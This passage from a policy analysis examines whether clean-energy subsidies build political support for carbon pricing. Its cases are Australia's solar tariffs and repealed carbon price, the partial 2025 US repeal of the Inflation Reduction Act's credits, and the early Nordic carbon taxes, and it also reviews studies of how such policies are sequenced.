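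### Australia's solar tariffs

Between 2008 and 2010 most Australian states introduced feed-in tariffs for rooftop solar panels. New South Wales had the most generous tariff, which paid households 60 cents for every kilowatt-hour they produced, including electricity they used themselves. That was about three times the retail price. Most other states paid 44 to 60 cents, but only for electricity sent to the grid. The federal government also subsidised the panels. As in Spain, panel prices fell quickly and far more people applied than officials had expected.

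New South Wales closed its tariff to new applicants in April 2011. The following month, a newly elected conservative government proposed to cut the rate for existing owners from 60 cents to 40. Solar owners protested, some of its own legislators objected, and the government dropped the plan within weeks. The sum at stake was much smaller than in Spain, where the government was in a debt crisis, and the solar owners were voters in almost every district. The other states closed their high tariffs to new applicants over the next two years or so but let existing owners keep them, in some cases until 2028.

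Households without solar panels helped pay for the solar tariffs. The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, estimates that environmental schemes, including these tariffs, added A$103 to the average annual household bill between 2007–08 and 2018–19, or 41 percent of the total increase of about A$250 after inflation. Networks, wholesale electricity and retailers accounted for the rest. The ACCC also found that the average household paid about A$550 a year more than one with panels. Most of this gap exists because solar owners buy less electricity, not because of subsidies.

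In 2018 the ACCC recommended that state budgets take over the remaining cost of the old tariffs, as Queensland's had, and that the federal subsidy for small solar systems be abolished by 2021. The Smart Energy Council, a solar industry association, urged the government to rule out abolition (Lethal Heating, *The ACCC says your energy bills are too*, 2018). The conservative federal government kept the subsidy.

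### The carbon price

Australia's Labor Party failed twice to pass an emissions trading scheme (ETS) in 2009. During the 2010 election campaign its leader, Julia Gillard, said that her government would not introduce a carbon tax. She then needed the Greens' support to govern, and they wanted a carbon price. The carbon price began on 1 July 2012 and was due to become an ETS within three years. A few hundred large emitters initially paid A$23 a tonne.

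Household bills had been rising steeply for years, mainly because network companies were spending heavily on poles and wires. Networks still made up 43 percent of the costs passed on to customers in 2018, according to Allens' *ACCC's plan to lower network costs for consumers* (2018). The federal Treasury expected the carbon price to add about 10 percent to household electricity prices. This increase came all at once, on a known date, after a broken promise. In New South Wales, the state government had bills carry a notice estimating what the carbon price and federal green schemes cost a typical household, but there was no similar notice about network costs.

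Gillard's government compensated households for the carbon price by raising pensions and lifting the tax-free allowance from A$6,000 to A$18,200. Tony Abbott, who led the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties, promised to abolish the carbon price and let people keep this compensation. Households therefore had nothing obvious to lose from repeal. Abbott won the 2013 election, and parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014. Electricity prices fell by 5.1 percent that quarter.

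Kelsey attributed the failure of Australia's earlier cap-and-trade plan to weak renewable policies, but that explanation fits the repeal of the carbon price less well. Australia had had a national renewable target since 2001, and more than a million homes had solar panels by the 2013 election. Those households had a small interest in the carbon price because it raised the price of the electricity they no longer had to buy. Households that received a fixed 60-cent tariff for all their output did not get this benefit.

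There is little direct evidence of what solar owners thought of the carbon price. Abbott campaigned to repeal it while promising subsidies for a million more solar roofs, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two. Solar Citizens, a group founded in 2013 to represent panel owners, concentrated on protecting support for solar. This suggests that panel owners could be organised to defend solar policy much more readily than carbon pricing, as with Germany's renewable industry.

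### What outlived it

| Policy | Threat | Main defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | Repeal bills, 2013–14 | Labor and the Greens | Repealed in 2014 |
| Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank with A$10 billion to invest | Abolition bills, 2013–14 | Labor, the Greens and Clive Palmer's senators | Kept |
| Target for large renewable plants | A 2014 government review that proposed closing it to new projects | Renewable companies, Labor, the Greens and Palmer's senators | Cut in 2015 from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours a year by 2020 |
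| Subsidy for small solar systems | The same review, then the ACCC in 2018 | Solar owners and installers | Kept |

Palmer was a mining businessman with coal interests, and his party held the deciding votes in the Senate. Its senators voted to repeal the carbon price but refused to abolish the bank or the renewable target. He had no obvious stake in clean energy, so the survival of these policies owed much to an unusual election result. They were also easier to defend than the carbon price. The bank made loans that it expected borrowers to repay, so abolishing it would not have saved much money, and it did not appear on household bills.

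Investment had almost stopped while the target's future was in doubt. Renewable companies bargained, and the industry's main association accepted a lower target in return for certainty. Labor also agreed to the cut.

Rooftop solar has kept growing, reaching more than four million systems by 2025. In July 2025 the federal government extended the small-scale subsidy to home batteries, and the ACCC's *Inquiry into the National Electricity Market report* (2026) credits the programme with a significant increase in installations. An ACCC commissioner called solar panels and batteries a compelling option for Australians "who can afford the upfront cost", according to ECD Online's *Solar retailers and installers must prepare for scrutiny*. Tenants and many flat owners can't install panels even if they have the money.

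### Limits for large emitters

Australia returned to regulating industrial emissions through a rule that Abbott's government had designed. The safeguard mechanism, in force since 2016, sets an emissions limit for each site that emits more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The original limits were too loose to constrain many companies. After Labor regained power in 2022, it agreed with the Greens to lower the limits by 4.9 percent a year from July 2023 until 2030.

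Suppose a factory with steady output has an emissions limit of 1 million tonnes one year and 951,000 tonnes the next. If it still emits 1 million tonnes, it has to buy 49,000 credits from sites that emitted less than their limits or from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. At the initial maximum price of A$75 a credit, this would cost about A$3.7 million. The mechanism works like a carbon price on the excess emissions, but it covers only about 215 sites and puts no charge on household electricity. Several large business groups accepted the reform, partly because they wanted a stable policy. Its passage depended on the new parliament, and solar owners did not play a prominent part.

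Labor won again in May 2025, with a larger majority. The Liberals abandoned their commitment to net-zero emissions that November. In September 2026 the Coalition promised to repeal the Climate Change Act of 2022, remove the safeguard mechanism, end the efficiency standard for new vehicles and revoke four offshore wind zones (MacroBusiness 2026, *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing*). It would begin these changes within 30 days of taking office (Hannam 2026, *Dumb and desperate*).

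Some people who want stricter climate policy also criticize the Safeguard Mechanism. Bulling's *Have your say* (2026), a campaigners' guide to the government's current review, calls it Australia's only federal law for reducing climate pollution. But The Point's October opinion piece, *The Safeguard Mechanism is a key barrier to Australia's fossil phaseout*, attacks it as an obstacle to ending fossil fuel use.

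### Who pays and who can benefit

| Policy | Who paid | How visibly | How those who paid could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's tariff | Electricity customers | A surcharge on bills until 2022 | By owning panels or a share in a wind farm |
| Ontario's tariff | Electricity customers | Within the general electricity charge | By owning panels or leasing land, but few did |
| Canada's consumer charge | Buyers of petrol and heating fuel | In the price of each purchase | Through a rebate |
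| Australia's solar tariffs | Electricity customers, especially those without panels | Mostly within general charges | By owning panels, which suited homeowners |
| Australia's carbon price | Large emitters, then their customers | A sudden rise, with notices on some bills | Through tax cuts and pensions that outlasted it |
| Safeguard mechanism | About 215 industrial sites | Hardly at all | By selling credits |

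The costs were hard to see in Ontario, which delayed the backlash but did not prevent it. Compensation did not save a carbon price in Canada or Australia, even though many Canadian households received more in rebates than they paid in direct charges. Solar panels created more durable support, perhaps because owners can see them on the roof and know which policy paid for them. But that support was mainly for solar payments, and owning panels gave people only a weak reason to defend a carbon price on coal plants.

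## The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal in 2025

The United States tried subsidies on a much larger scale than Ontario or Australia. A cap-and-trade bill had failed in the Senate in 2010. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which Joe Biden signed in August 2022, instead offered tax credits for clean power, factories, electric cars and home improvements, and placed few requirements on polluters. Congress put no limit on most of the credits, so their cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, a University of Oxford policy brief (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025), cites an estimate of up to $1.2 trillion over ten years.

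The developer of a new clean power plant could usually claim a tax credit worth either 30 percent of the plant's cost or a set amount for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced over ten years. On a $100 million solar farm, the first option was worth $30 million, or $40 million in an "energy community", typically an area with fossil fuel jobs and high unemployment. Manufacturers could claim another credit for the solar panels, batteries and wind turbine parts they made.

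The law's supporters expected that voters near new projects would reward Democrats and that companies would lobby for the credits that protected their investments. They thought pressure from both groups would make Republican members of Congress hesitate to repeal the law. The journalist Robinson Meyer had popularised a version of this idea in 2021 as the "green vortex", borrowing from Kelsey's green spiral. The strategy depended on investment in Republican districts, and most of the money did go there. Mihan and Fankhauser counted $421 billion of private clean energy investment between August 2022 and September 2024, of which $327 billion, or 78 percent, was in districts that Republicans represented.

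### Republican letters and Republican votes

In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the credits if their party won the coming elections. Fourteen of them were still in the House in January 2025, when Mihan and Fankhauser tried to predict who would oppose a large-scale repeal. They scored the other Republicans on the investment in their districts, how competitive their seats were and how they had voted on environmental questions. This added 18 likely opponents, for a total of 32. The Republican majority was three seats at most, so Mihan and Fankhauser concluded that even a large partial repeal would be difficult. They also warned that party leaders might pressure some of the signatories into voting for a repeal.

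The group seemed to be growing. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking for any changes to be "targeted and pragmatic", according to Utility Dive. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who organised the letter, summed up its message as "Don't just think you can repeal these things and have our support" (Siegel and Bikales, 2025, *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*).

Republicans put the repeal into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that also contained Donald Trump's tax cuts. It passed the House in May by 215 votes to 214. Thirteen of the 14 remaining signatories of the 2024 letter voted for it. The other, Garbarino, missed the vote because he had fallen asleep, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn't vote for Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'*.

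Two weeks later, Garbarino and several colleagues asked the Senate to soften the bill they had just helped to pass. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick (2025), they said they were "proud" to have prevented a full repeal. But the House bill would have denied several credits to projects that had not begun construction within 60 days of enactment. They asked for more workable deadlines and for companies to keep the right to sell their credits to other taxpayers. The final law gave wind and solar developers a year to begin construction. It also kept the right to sell credits, according to EESI, an environmental policy organisation. The letter may have helped, although some Republican senators also wanted a slower phase-out.

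The House approved the final version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. If two more Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed on a tie. All 14 signatories voted yes. Of the 32, only Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania voted no, and his district had received none of the investment that the brief counted. He objected mainly to cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to *The 2 House Republicans who voted no on Trump's sweeping domestic policy bill* (Hutzler and Peller, 2025).

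| Republican | Clean energy investment in district | Seat in 2024 | Signed 2024 letter | Final vote on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Hudson, North Carolina | $12.8 billion | Safe | No | Yes |
| Mark Amodei, Nevada | $10.3 billion | Safe | Yes | Yes |
| Tony Gonzales, Texas | $7.2 billion | Safe | No | Yes |
| Tim Walberg, Michigan | $3.9 billion | Safe | No | Yes |
| Nick LaLota, New York | $3.9 billion | Fairly safe | Yes | Yes |
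| Brian Fitzpatrick, Pennsylvania | None | Fairly safe | No | No |

Investment did little to predict even who signed the letter. Only two of the 25 Republicans with the most investment in their districts, Amodei and LaLota, had signed it. Many of the other signatories held competitive seats, so they may have been trying to appeal to moderate voters as much as to protect local projects.

### What Congress ended and what it kept

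The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes most of the changes. The budget figures are official forecasts up to 2033 or 2034.

| Credit | Change in 2025 | Federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles bought after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended after 2025 | Saves $99 billion |
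| New wind and solar plants | Must begin construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 | Saves $152 billion, including changes for other clean power |
| New nuclear, geothermal and hydropower plants, and storage | Full credits until the early 2030s | Included above |
| Clean energy factories | Kept for solar and battery parts; ends sooner for wind parts | Saves $49 billion |
| Hydrogen | Must begin construction before 2028 instead of 2033 | Saves $6 billion |
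| Existing nuclear plants | Kept | No change |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with a higher rate for carbon dioxide that companies reuse | Costs $11 billion |
| Clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel | Costs $26 billion, including a biodiesel credit |

Many of the surviving credits also came with new restrictions on companies with links to China and a few other countries.

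Several of the surviving tax credits had powerful supporters. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists nuclear power, biofuels, carbon capture and hydropower among the 2025 law's winners, alongside oil, gas and coal. Companies that inject captured carbon dioxide into wells to force out more oil can now receive up to $85 a ton, the same as companies that only bury it, according to E&E News' *How the megabill shakes up fossil fuels, renewables*. Producers of coal for steelmaking also gained access to the factory credit. The political scientist Alexander Gazmararian said in Heatmap News' *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed* that carmakers seem to have fought harder for the factory credit than for the credit for electric car buyers.

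Lobbying strength does not explain the whole pattern. Geothermal power is a far smaller industry than wind or solar, yet it largely kept its credits, as Canary Media's *Geothermal survives in 'big, beautiful' budget bill* reports. It can supply electricity at any hour, and neither party had made it a symbol of climate policy. Wind and solar had determined opponents. CNN (2025) reports that Alex Epstein, a campaigner for fossil fuels, advised members of Congress to end all energy subsidies, but "above all" those for "grid-destroying solar and wind". The credits that Congress cut most were also among the most expensive, and Republicans needed money for their tax cuts. These accounts include no measure of how hard each industry lobbied, so cost and political image may explain just as well which credits survived.

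Congress also kept the older credits for wind and solar plants that had begun construction before 2025, so the United States, unlike Spain, avoided a large retroactive cut. In 2023, official forecasters had estimated that repealing the IRA's extension of those credits would save $106 billion. Keeping the credits protected investors, but it also gave companies with projects under way less reason to fight for companies that had not yet started.

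A year after the repeal, Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026) found that the outlook for wind, solar and electric cars had worsened but was not close to a collapse. Electric cars had fallen to 5.9 percent of new car sales. Hart, in *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech Silver Lining*, argues that the surviving incentives for geothermal, advanced nuclear and storage may do more to cut global emissions than the credits Congress ended. For wind and solar, the repeal created the kind of interruption that Peng found costly in modelling.

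### Noticing a project and thanking the governor

Voters near a new factory could pressure their representative only if they noticed it and connected it to federal policy. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested both conditions. They surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024, calculated how far each lived from the nearest new project, and compared people within the same state. They also adjusted for differences such as income, education, party and the local economy.

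About 27 percent of respondents had seen a new clean energy project in their community in the previous year. The fifth of respondents living closest to a new factory were 6.3 percentage points more likely than the farthest fifth to have seen a project. For wind and solar farms, the difference was 6.6 points. But people who lived closer were no more likely to hold Biden responsible. The survey could rule out an effect larger than about 7 points, but not a smaller one.

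Overall, 41 percent of respondents thought Biden was very or extremely responsible for clean energy investment in their state, and the share who said this of their governor was 8 points higher. Asking about the respondent's own state may have favoured governors. Governors had also sought credit more actively. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 factory projects and found that governors had commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Companies thanked governors and local officials most often. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden.

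Gazmararian saw this in 2023 in Weirton, West Virginia, where Form Energy was building a battery factory on the site of an old steel mill. When he asked a local politician who was responsible for the factory, the politician jokingly credited Baby Dog, the governor's pet, which used to attend ribbon-cuttings. The governor did have a fair claim to some of the credit, because the state had offered its own incentives.

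### Two Ford battery sites

In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared the 2024 presidential vote in counties that had received clean energy factories under Biden with the vote in similar counties that had not. They ran three statistical models on each of three samples, and every estimate of the factories' effect on support for Kamala Harris was close to zero and not statistically significant. The factories did not reduce her vote either, whereas Ontario's Liberals had lost votes near wind turbines.

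To understand why, they interviewed people near two battery factories that Ford was building. The site near Marshall, Michigan, was supposed to create 1,700 jobs, or one for every 78 people in the county. The one in Hardin County, Kentucky, a joint venture with the Korean company SK On, was supposed to create 5,000, or one for every 22.

Almost everyone interviewed valued the jobs, but most credited the states, which had helped pay for land, roads and other infrastructure. Local leaders who had worked to attract Ford did not think a repeal would affect them. "What we've got, the money we need, it's in place," they said. Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the exception. They knew the law rewarded employers for training apprentices, and one feared that ending the credits for buyers would kill the electric car industry. But another had trouble convincing his members that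 Trump would take away policies that helped them.

Politicians did little to explain the connection. Debbie Stabenow, a Democratic senator from Michigan, was the only federal legislator from either area to link a factory to the IRA, in a single tweet about the Marshall plant. Walberg, the area's Republican representative, did not acknowledge the announcement. He and Kentucky's Republican legislators later criticised electric cars for their dependence on Chinese suppliers and questioned whether Americans wanted them.

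Opponents of the Marshall factory organised more effectively than its supporters. In a township primary in August 2024, three challengers who had criticised the incumbents for supporting the factory won easily. Nothing similar happened in Kentucky, perhaps because the state had bought the land more than two decades earlier and there was no local council to vote out. Bergquist and Shepherd point out that people who disliked the sites already lived in the area, while many of the future factory workers had not yet arrived.

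### More support for renewables, but not for limits on emissions

A third study, Balkir's *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026), found that the credits did change opinion. Balkir used the bonus for energy communities as a natural experiment. Under the rule he studied, an area qualified if it had a minimum share of fossil fuel jobs and an unemployment rate at or above the national average. He compared 585 counties that received the bonus with 746 that had enough fossil fuel jobs but lower unemployment. The counties with the bonus gained about 33 percent more renewable capacity than the others. Developers had planned much of this capacity before the IRA, and without those projects the gain was 11 percent.

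Balkir then compared answers to a large annual survey before and after the new plants began to arrive. Support for requiring each state to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points more in the counties with the bonus. Republicans accounted for most of the change. Their support rose by 10.5 points from about 50 percent, and it rose most among those with family incomes between $20,000 and $60,000. Construction wages also grew about 7 percent more in these counties, which may partly explain the increased support. Parents in both parties also became more supportive, perhaps because wind and solar farms pay property taxes that fund schools.

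The survey also asked about federal limits on carbon emissions and stricter enforcement of clean air and water laws, and support for neither changed significantly. The study could have missed small increases, and it covers only two years after the law. Still, it provides unusually direct evidence on whether support for clean energy turns into support for limits on emissions, and in these counties that apparently did not happen.

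Support for renewable quotas increased even though the 2021 version of the question mentioned that electricity prices might "increase a little". Some Republicans were therefore becoming more willing to accept a rule that would cost them a little, as long as it led to more of the renewable energy development their area was already benefiting from.

This finding is consistent with the other two studies, because people can like wind farms more without thanking Biden or voting for his party. For example, a Republican electrician whose wages rise after a wind farm comes to his county might start to support renewable quotas, but thank the governor, vote for Trump as before and never hear that his representative has voted to end the credit. The local benefits also differed, because Balkir studied areas with larger credits for power plants, while Bergquist and Shepherd studied factories.

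### Why so few Republicans defended the credits

Party loyalty is the explanation that best fits the votes. A Republican who wanted to save the credits would have had to help defeat the president's most important bill, which also contained tax cuts the party had promised. Nordhaus argues in *After the Green Vortex* that Republicans in districts with clean energy projects cared more about Medicaid and the deduction for state and local taxes. CBS News reports, for example, that Garbarino pressed for a larger deduction and that Johnson praised his role in the negotiations. The vote therefore shows that members ranked the credits below other goals, though they may still have valued them. A separate bill to repeal only the credits might have failed.

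Nordhaus also points out that Congress largely spared two laws it had passed with Republican votes, the 2021 infrastructure law and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Republicans seem to have cared more about whether they had voted for a programme than whether its money went to their districts. The two laws also paid for roads and computer chips, which were less controversial than wind farms.

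Some defenders of the IRA think it needed more time. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* argues that four years under Harris would have allowed the investments to produce results and made repeal harder. The IRA was partially repealed less than three years after it passed, while the German wind industry had seven years to grow before it defended its tariff in 1997. Many of the planned American factories had not yet opened, so they had few workers to campaign for them.

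Time alone would probably not have been enough. Gazmararian and colleagues found no increase in credit for Biden even near operating factories. Bergquist and Shepherd add that an earlier IRA would not have brought the Ford jobs much sooner. Ford had announced the Kentucky project in 2021, before the law existed, and both states had been trying to attract a carmaker to these sites for decades. This is a good argument against the idea that Democrats should have passed the law sooner, but it is weaker evidence of what several more years of operation would have done. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would shift both sites away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

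The Ford projects also complicate the idea that the Democrats' main failure was not publicising what they had done. If the factories would have come anyway, residents were partly right not to credit the IRA. The same is true of the wind and solar projects that developers had planned before 2022. Mihan and Fankhauser assumed that companies announcing projects after the law passed intended to use its credits, but a company can claim a credit for a project it would have built anyway.

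Even benefits that went directly to consumers did not always survive. According to the Congressional Research Service, almost 488,000 taxpayers claimed a credit averaging $6,709 for new electric cars in 2023. The credit was easy to connect to federal policy, yet the 2025 law ended it within three months. One likely reason is that people who had already bought their cars had nothing to lose, whereas pensioners would miss their next payment if their pensions were cut. Gazmararian draws a similar contrast with Barack Obama's health insurance law, much of which survived Republican attempts to repeal it in 2017, when people stood to lose protections they already had.

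These explanations overlap. As Gazmararian said in the Heatmap interview, a company can tell a Republican legislator that it needs a credit, but the legislator has less reason to defy the party if voters will not understand what they lost. Companies seem a more promising source of pressure than voters because they employ people to follow legislation. The survival of the factory credit is consistent with this, although Gazmararian did not study lobbying directly.

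Nordhaus calls the House vote of May 2025 "the nail in the coffin" for the green vortex. That is fair if it refers to the prediction that local investment would make Republicans vote to keep the law. But it is too sweeping if it refers to the more modest claim that subsidies create people who defend them, because companies and some Republicans obtained changes and many credits survived. The repeal also could not show whether subsidies lead to emissions limits, since Congress was not considering any.

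The limited evidence on that question is discouraging. Meyer, who conducted the Heatmap interview, noted that the United Auto Workers had cheered Trump's repeal of emissions rules, even though Biden had done more for the union than any president in a long time. The union's members still earn much of their living from large petrol vehicles. But local union leaders told Gazmararian that they needed the factory credit.

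The Biden administration also adopted stricter rules for cars and appliances while the first factories were still under construction, without waiting for the subsidies to build support. Slow Boring argues that these rules caused much more backlash than the tax credits, and that Democrats never fully committed to a strategy based on investment. Nobody has measured how many votes Democrats lost because of the rules, but Republicans could campaign against them long before most of the new factories had hired anyone.

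## Whether falling costs or new interest groups did the work

A subsidy for solar power makes panels cheaper and creates companies that sell and install them. If the same government regulates power stations ten years later, either change could explain the regulation. The committed-capital effect could also explain it, because existing solar farms already supply electricity, so the country can close coal plants with less fear of shortages.

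In the earlier invented example, a carbon price passed only when the subsidy had both lowered costs and created an industry. A real government might need only one of these. To find out, researchers would have to observe costs falling without a new industry, or an industry growing without falling costs, but most subsidies produce both.

Subsidies can also come before regulation without influencing it. If voters care about climate change, their government may adopt both and start with the easier one. Or a government that has already decided to introduce a carbon price in ten years may subsidise clean technology now to soften the effect on households, so the future carbon price is the reason for the subsidy. This still counts as sequencing if the carbon price would have failed without the subsidy, but the order of events can't show whether it would have.

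### Counting policies in 37 countries

The broadest statistical evidence comes from Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*. They studied the 19 countries in the G20 and 18 other large emitters, and counted 15 of these as having a national carbon price by the end of 2020. They sorted climate policies into eight types:

- regulation
- subsidies and other financial incentives
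- information and education
- policy support, such as targets and strategies
- research, development and deployment
- voluntary agreements
- public procurement and investment
- carbon pricing

They also distinguished six sectors: electricity and heat, transport, buildings, industry, agriculture and forestry, and a general category. A country scores one point for each type of policy it has used in each sector, so its total can range from 0 to 48. A second subsidy for power plants therefore adds nothing to the score, however large it is.

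Linsenmeier and colleagues worked out the usual order by checking, for each pair of policy types, which one countries already had when they adopted the other. Carbon pricing came last in every sector when they pooled the 15 countries, and 12 of the 15 adopted it last when taken individually. The average gap between a country's other policies and its carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU members to 18 years in Canada.

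The 15 countries had an average score of 29.5 when they adopted carbon pricing. Countries without a national carbon price still averaged 23.9 at the end of 2020. When the researchers matched each adopter with a randomly chosen country that had no carbon price that year, and repeated this 1,000 times, the adopters scored about 11 points higher. This comparison is better evidence than the 2015 count of 54 jurisdictions, because that count left out places that had never priced carbon.

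However, national characteristics explain part of the difference. In a simple model, each extra point goes with about 11 percent higher odds of having a carbon price. Once the model includes income, education, corruption and fossil fuel reserves, the figure falls to about 5 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Some countries may just adopt more climate policies of every kind.

Among the 15 adopters, those with higher scores tended to start with a higher average economy-wide carbon price. One would expect this if earlier policies had removed barriers to stricter ones. But the result is sensitive to which countries are included, and five of the 15 (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom) joined the same European ETS, so they did not make five separate decisions.

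Recent adopters of carbon pricing had fewer other policies in place than early ones, after adjusting for national characteristics. Falling costs could explain this, because a country that can import cheap equipment needs fewer domestic policies before it prices carbon. Governments may also have copied each other's carbon prices. Linsenmeier and colleagues mention both possibilities and do not claim that the relationship between earlier policies and carbon pricing is necessarily causal.

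The policy groupings may also exaggerate how late carbon pricing comes, because carbon pricing is a single kind of policy, while "regulation" covers building codes, car standards, energy audits and ten other kinds of rule. A government that adopted policies in random order would probably adopt its first regulation before its carbon price. The four groups that tended to come early each combine at least ten kinds of policy, and the four that came late each combine six or fewer.

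The list of countries also omits the national carbon prices of Australia, which had one from 2012 to 2014, and South Korea, which has had a national ETS since 2015. More importantly, the study counts policies but does not measure lobbying, jobs or technology costs, so it can't show whether cheaper technology or new interest groups made the carbon price possible.

### The early Nordic carbon taxes

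Linsenmeier and colleagues left out Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark because the data on their other policies were incomplete. These countries introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992, long before wind and solar power became cheap, so they are good cases to check for exceptions.

Sweden had taxed energy since the 1920s, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden's carbon tax*. Officials designed the carbon tax in a hurry as part of a much larger tax reform, according to Hildingsson and Knaggård (2022) in *The Swedish Carbon Tax*. They proposed 250 kronor per tonne of carbon dioxide, which one of them called "a good, round number". They halved the energy tax and kept its discounts for energy-intensive industry. The liberal parties got a price on carbon, the Social Democrats revenue to help pay for income tax cuts, and industry protection from foreign competition.

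The three parties negotiating the reform had already agreed on the carbon tax, so they hardly discussed it. An economic crisis then brought down the government for two weeks in February 1990, and even industry had more urgent worries than the tax. Parties with 242 of the 349 seats in parliament supported the tax, which took effect in 1991.

A broad coalition for the tax formed only afterwards. The Conservatives embraced it in 2007, and industry came to accept it. Governments could adjust the general rate and the industrial discount separately, and between 2000 and 2004 they raised the general rate from 370 to 910 kronor but the industrial rate only from 185 to 191. Drivers were less content, and more than a million people signed a petition against petrol taxes in 2005 and 2006. Sweden is therefore a case of policy feedback, but the feedback came from the carbon tax itself and from how governments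 adjusted it.

Knaggård and Hildingsson (2025), in *The adoption of the Swedish carbon tax*, add that the tax reform does not explain why a carbon tax was part of it. Supporters could present the tax as an answer to both environmental and economic problems, and international networks of experts had spread the idea of taxing pollution. Knaggård and Hildingsson doubt that Sweden would have adopted the tax when it did without these influences.

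The other Nordic taxes also started with concessions or at low rates. Weishaar (2018), in *Introducing Carbon Taxes at Member State Level*, reports that Finland charged about €1.20 a tonne at first, after a political agreement to cut income taxes in return. By 2017 the rate was above €60. Denmark began taxing households in May 1992, at about €13 a tonne, and refunded the tax to businesses that year. From 1993 businesses paid half the rate, and the most energy-intensive paid as little as a tenth. Norway, however, put its highest rate on its most powerful fossil industry, oil and gas production, according to IISD's *Green Recovery Know-How From the Nordics*.

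Denmark fits the expected order best, because it had subsidised wind turbines since 1979 and had a turbine industry. But Weishaar, who interviewed one senior official in each of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, attributes the carbon taxes mainly to exemptions for industry and to the link with tax reform at a time of economic trouble, not to clean-technology companies. He also cites research that found similar motives in Ireland, Portugal and France, which introduced carbon taxes around 2010 when they needed money.

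Sweden and Norway also had the advantage of already generating nearly all their electricity from hydropower and, in Sweden, nuclear power, so a carbon tax had little effect on electricity bills. This resembles the committed-capital effect, although governments had mostly built these plants for reasons other than the climate. Low-carbon electricity can't explain Denmark's carbon tax, because Denmark still generated most of its electricity from coal.

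The Nordic countries introduced carbon taxes without a subsidised industry to lobby for them. Such an industry may still be useful elsewhere, because few governments get the chance to make a carbon tax less noticeable by combining it with a popular income tax cut, and the initial Nordic rates were low or full of exemptions.

### Ways to separate the effects

The move of solar manufacturing to China created something close to an experiment. Countries with no solar factories could import the cheap panels, so their costs fell with much less growth in solar interest groups. Researchers could compare them with manufacturing countries before and after the price collapse. The percentages in this table are invented and represent the share of countries that tightened their rules for polluters.

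| | Expensive panels | Cheap panels |
|---|---|---|
| No solar manufacturing | 10% | 25% |
| Solar manufacturing | 20% | 45% |

When panels became cheap, the share rose by 15 percentage points in countries without factories. When panels were expensive, having factories added 10 points. If the two effects added up, the share in countries with both cheap panels and factories would be 35 percent. It is 10 points higher, which would suggest that each effect strengthens the other, as in the earlier invented example.

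Real results would be harder to interpret because the 15 points would include the effects of other global changes in those years, such as growing public concern and the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Comparing sunny importing countries with cloudy ones would help, since cheap panels are worth more where there is more sun. But importing countries also have installers, who may lobby, so these countries are not entirely free of the interest-group effect.

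Researchers can also compare regions within one country, where equipment costs about the same but employment differs. Balkir's study of American counties made this comparison and found that clean-energy investment raised support for renewable quotas but not for limits on emissions. Such studies can measure how local jobs affect public opinion, but not how a national industry association influences a carbon bill, because its lobbying affects every region at once.

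Lobbying records are more direct evidence of the interest-group effect. Researchers could check whether subsidised companies later lobbied for regulation or only for their own subsidies. American companies have to disclose which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not which side they took, so researchers would also need the companies' letters and testimony.

Opponents of climate policy spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress between 2000 and 2016, roughly ten times what environmental groups and renewable energy companies spent, according to *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (Srivastav and Rafaty, 2022). A new clean industry could therefore grow quickly and still be outspent by these opponents.

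Time-series tests examine the order of changes within each country. In *Which drives what?*, Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas propose a Granger causality test, which checks whether past changes in one variable improve predictions of another beyond what the second variable's own past allows. They plan to apply it to climate targets, carbon prices and emissions cuts over about 20 years in the OECD, G20 and BRIC countries. The test could show, for example, whether carbon prices usually rise after emissions have fallen, as one would expect from the cost and committed-capital effects. Their conference abstract reports no results.

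Granger tests can indicate the wrong direction of causation when companies anticipate a policy. Suppose a government announces in 2010 that it will price carbon from 2015, and companies build wind farms to prepare. The wind farms would help predict the carbon price, even though companies built them because they expected it. Twenty annual observations per country is also a small sample for a Granger test, and none of these three variables measures lobbying or jobs.

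### What existing studies have found

In *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics*, Schmidt and Sewerin (2017) make a strong case that falling costs changed climate politics. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments bargained over how to share an economic burden, so each wanted an easy target. By the time of the Paris Agreement, they argue, cheaper technology had made climate policy look like an opportunity. But the opportunity they describe includes new local industries and jobs, so their argument combines the cost effect with the interest-group effect. They acknowledge that researchers had not yet established the causal links or tested them statistically.

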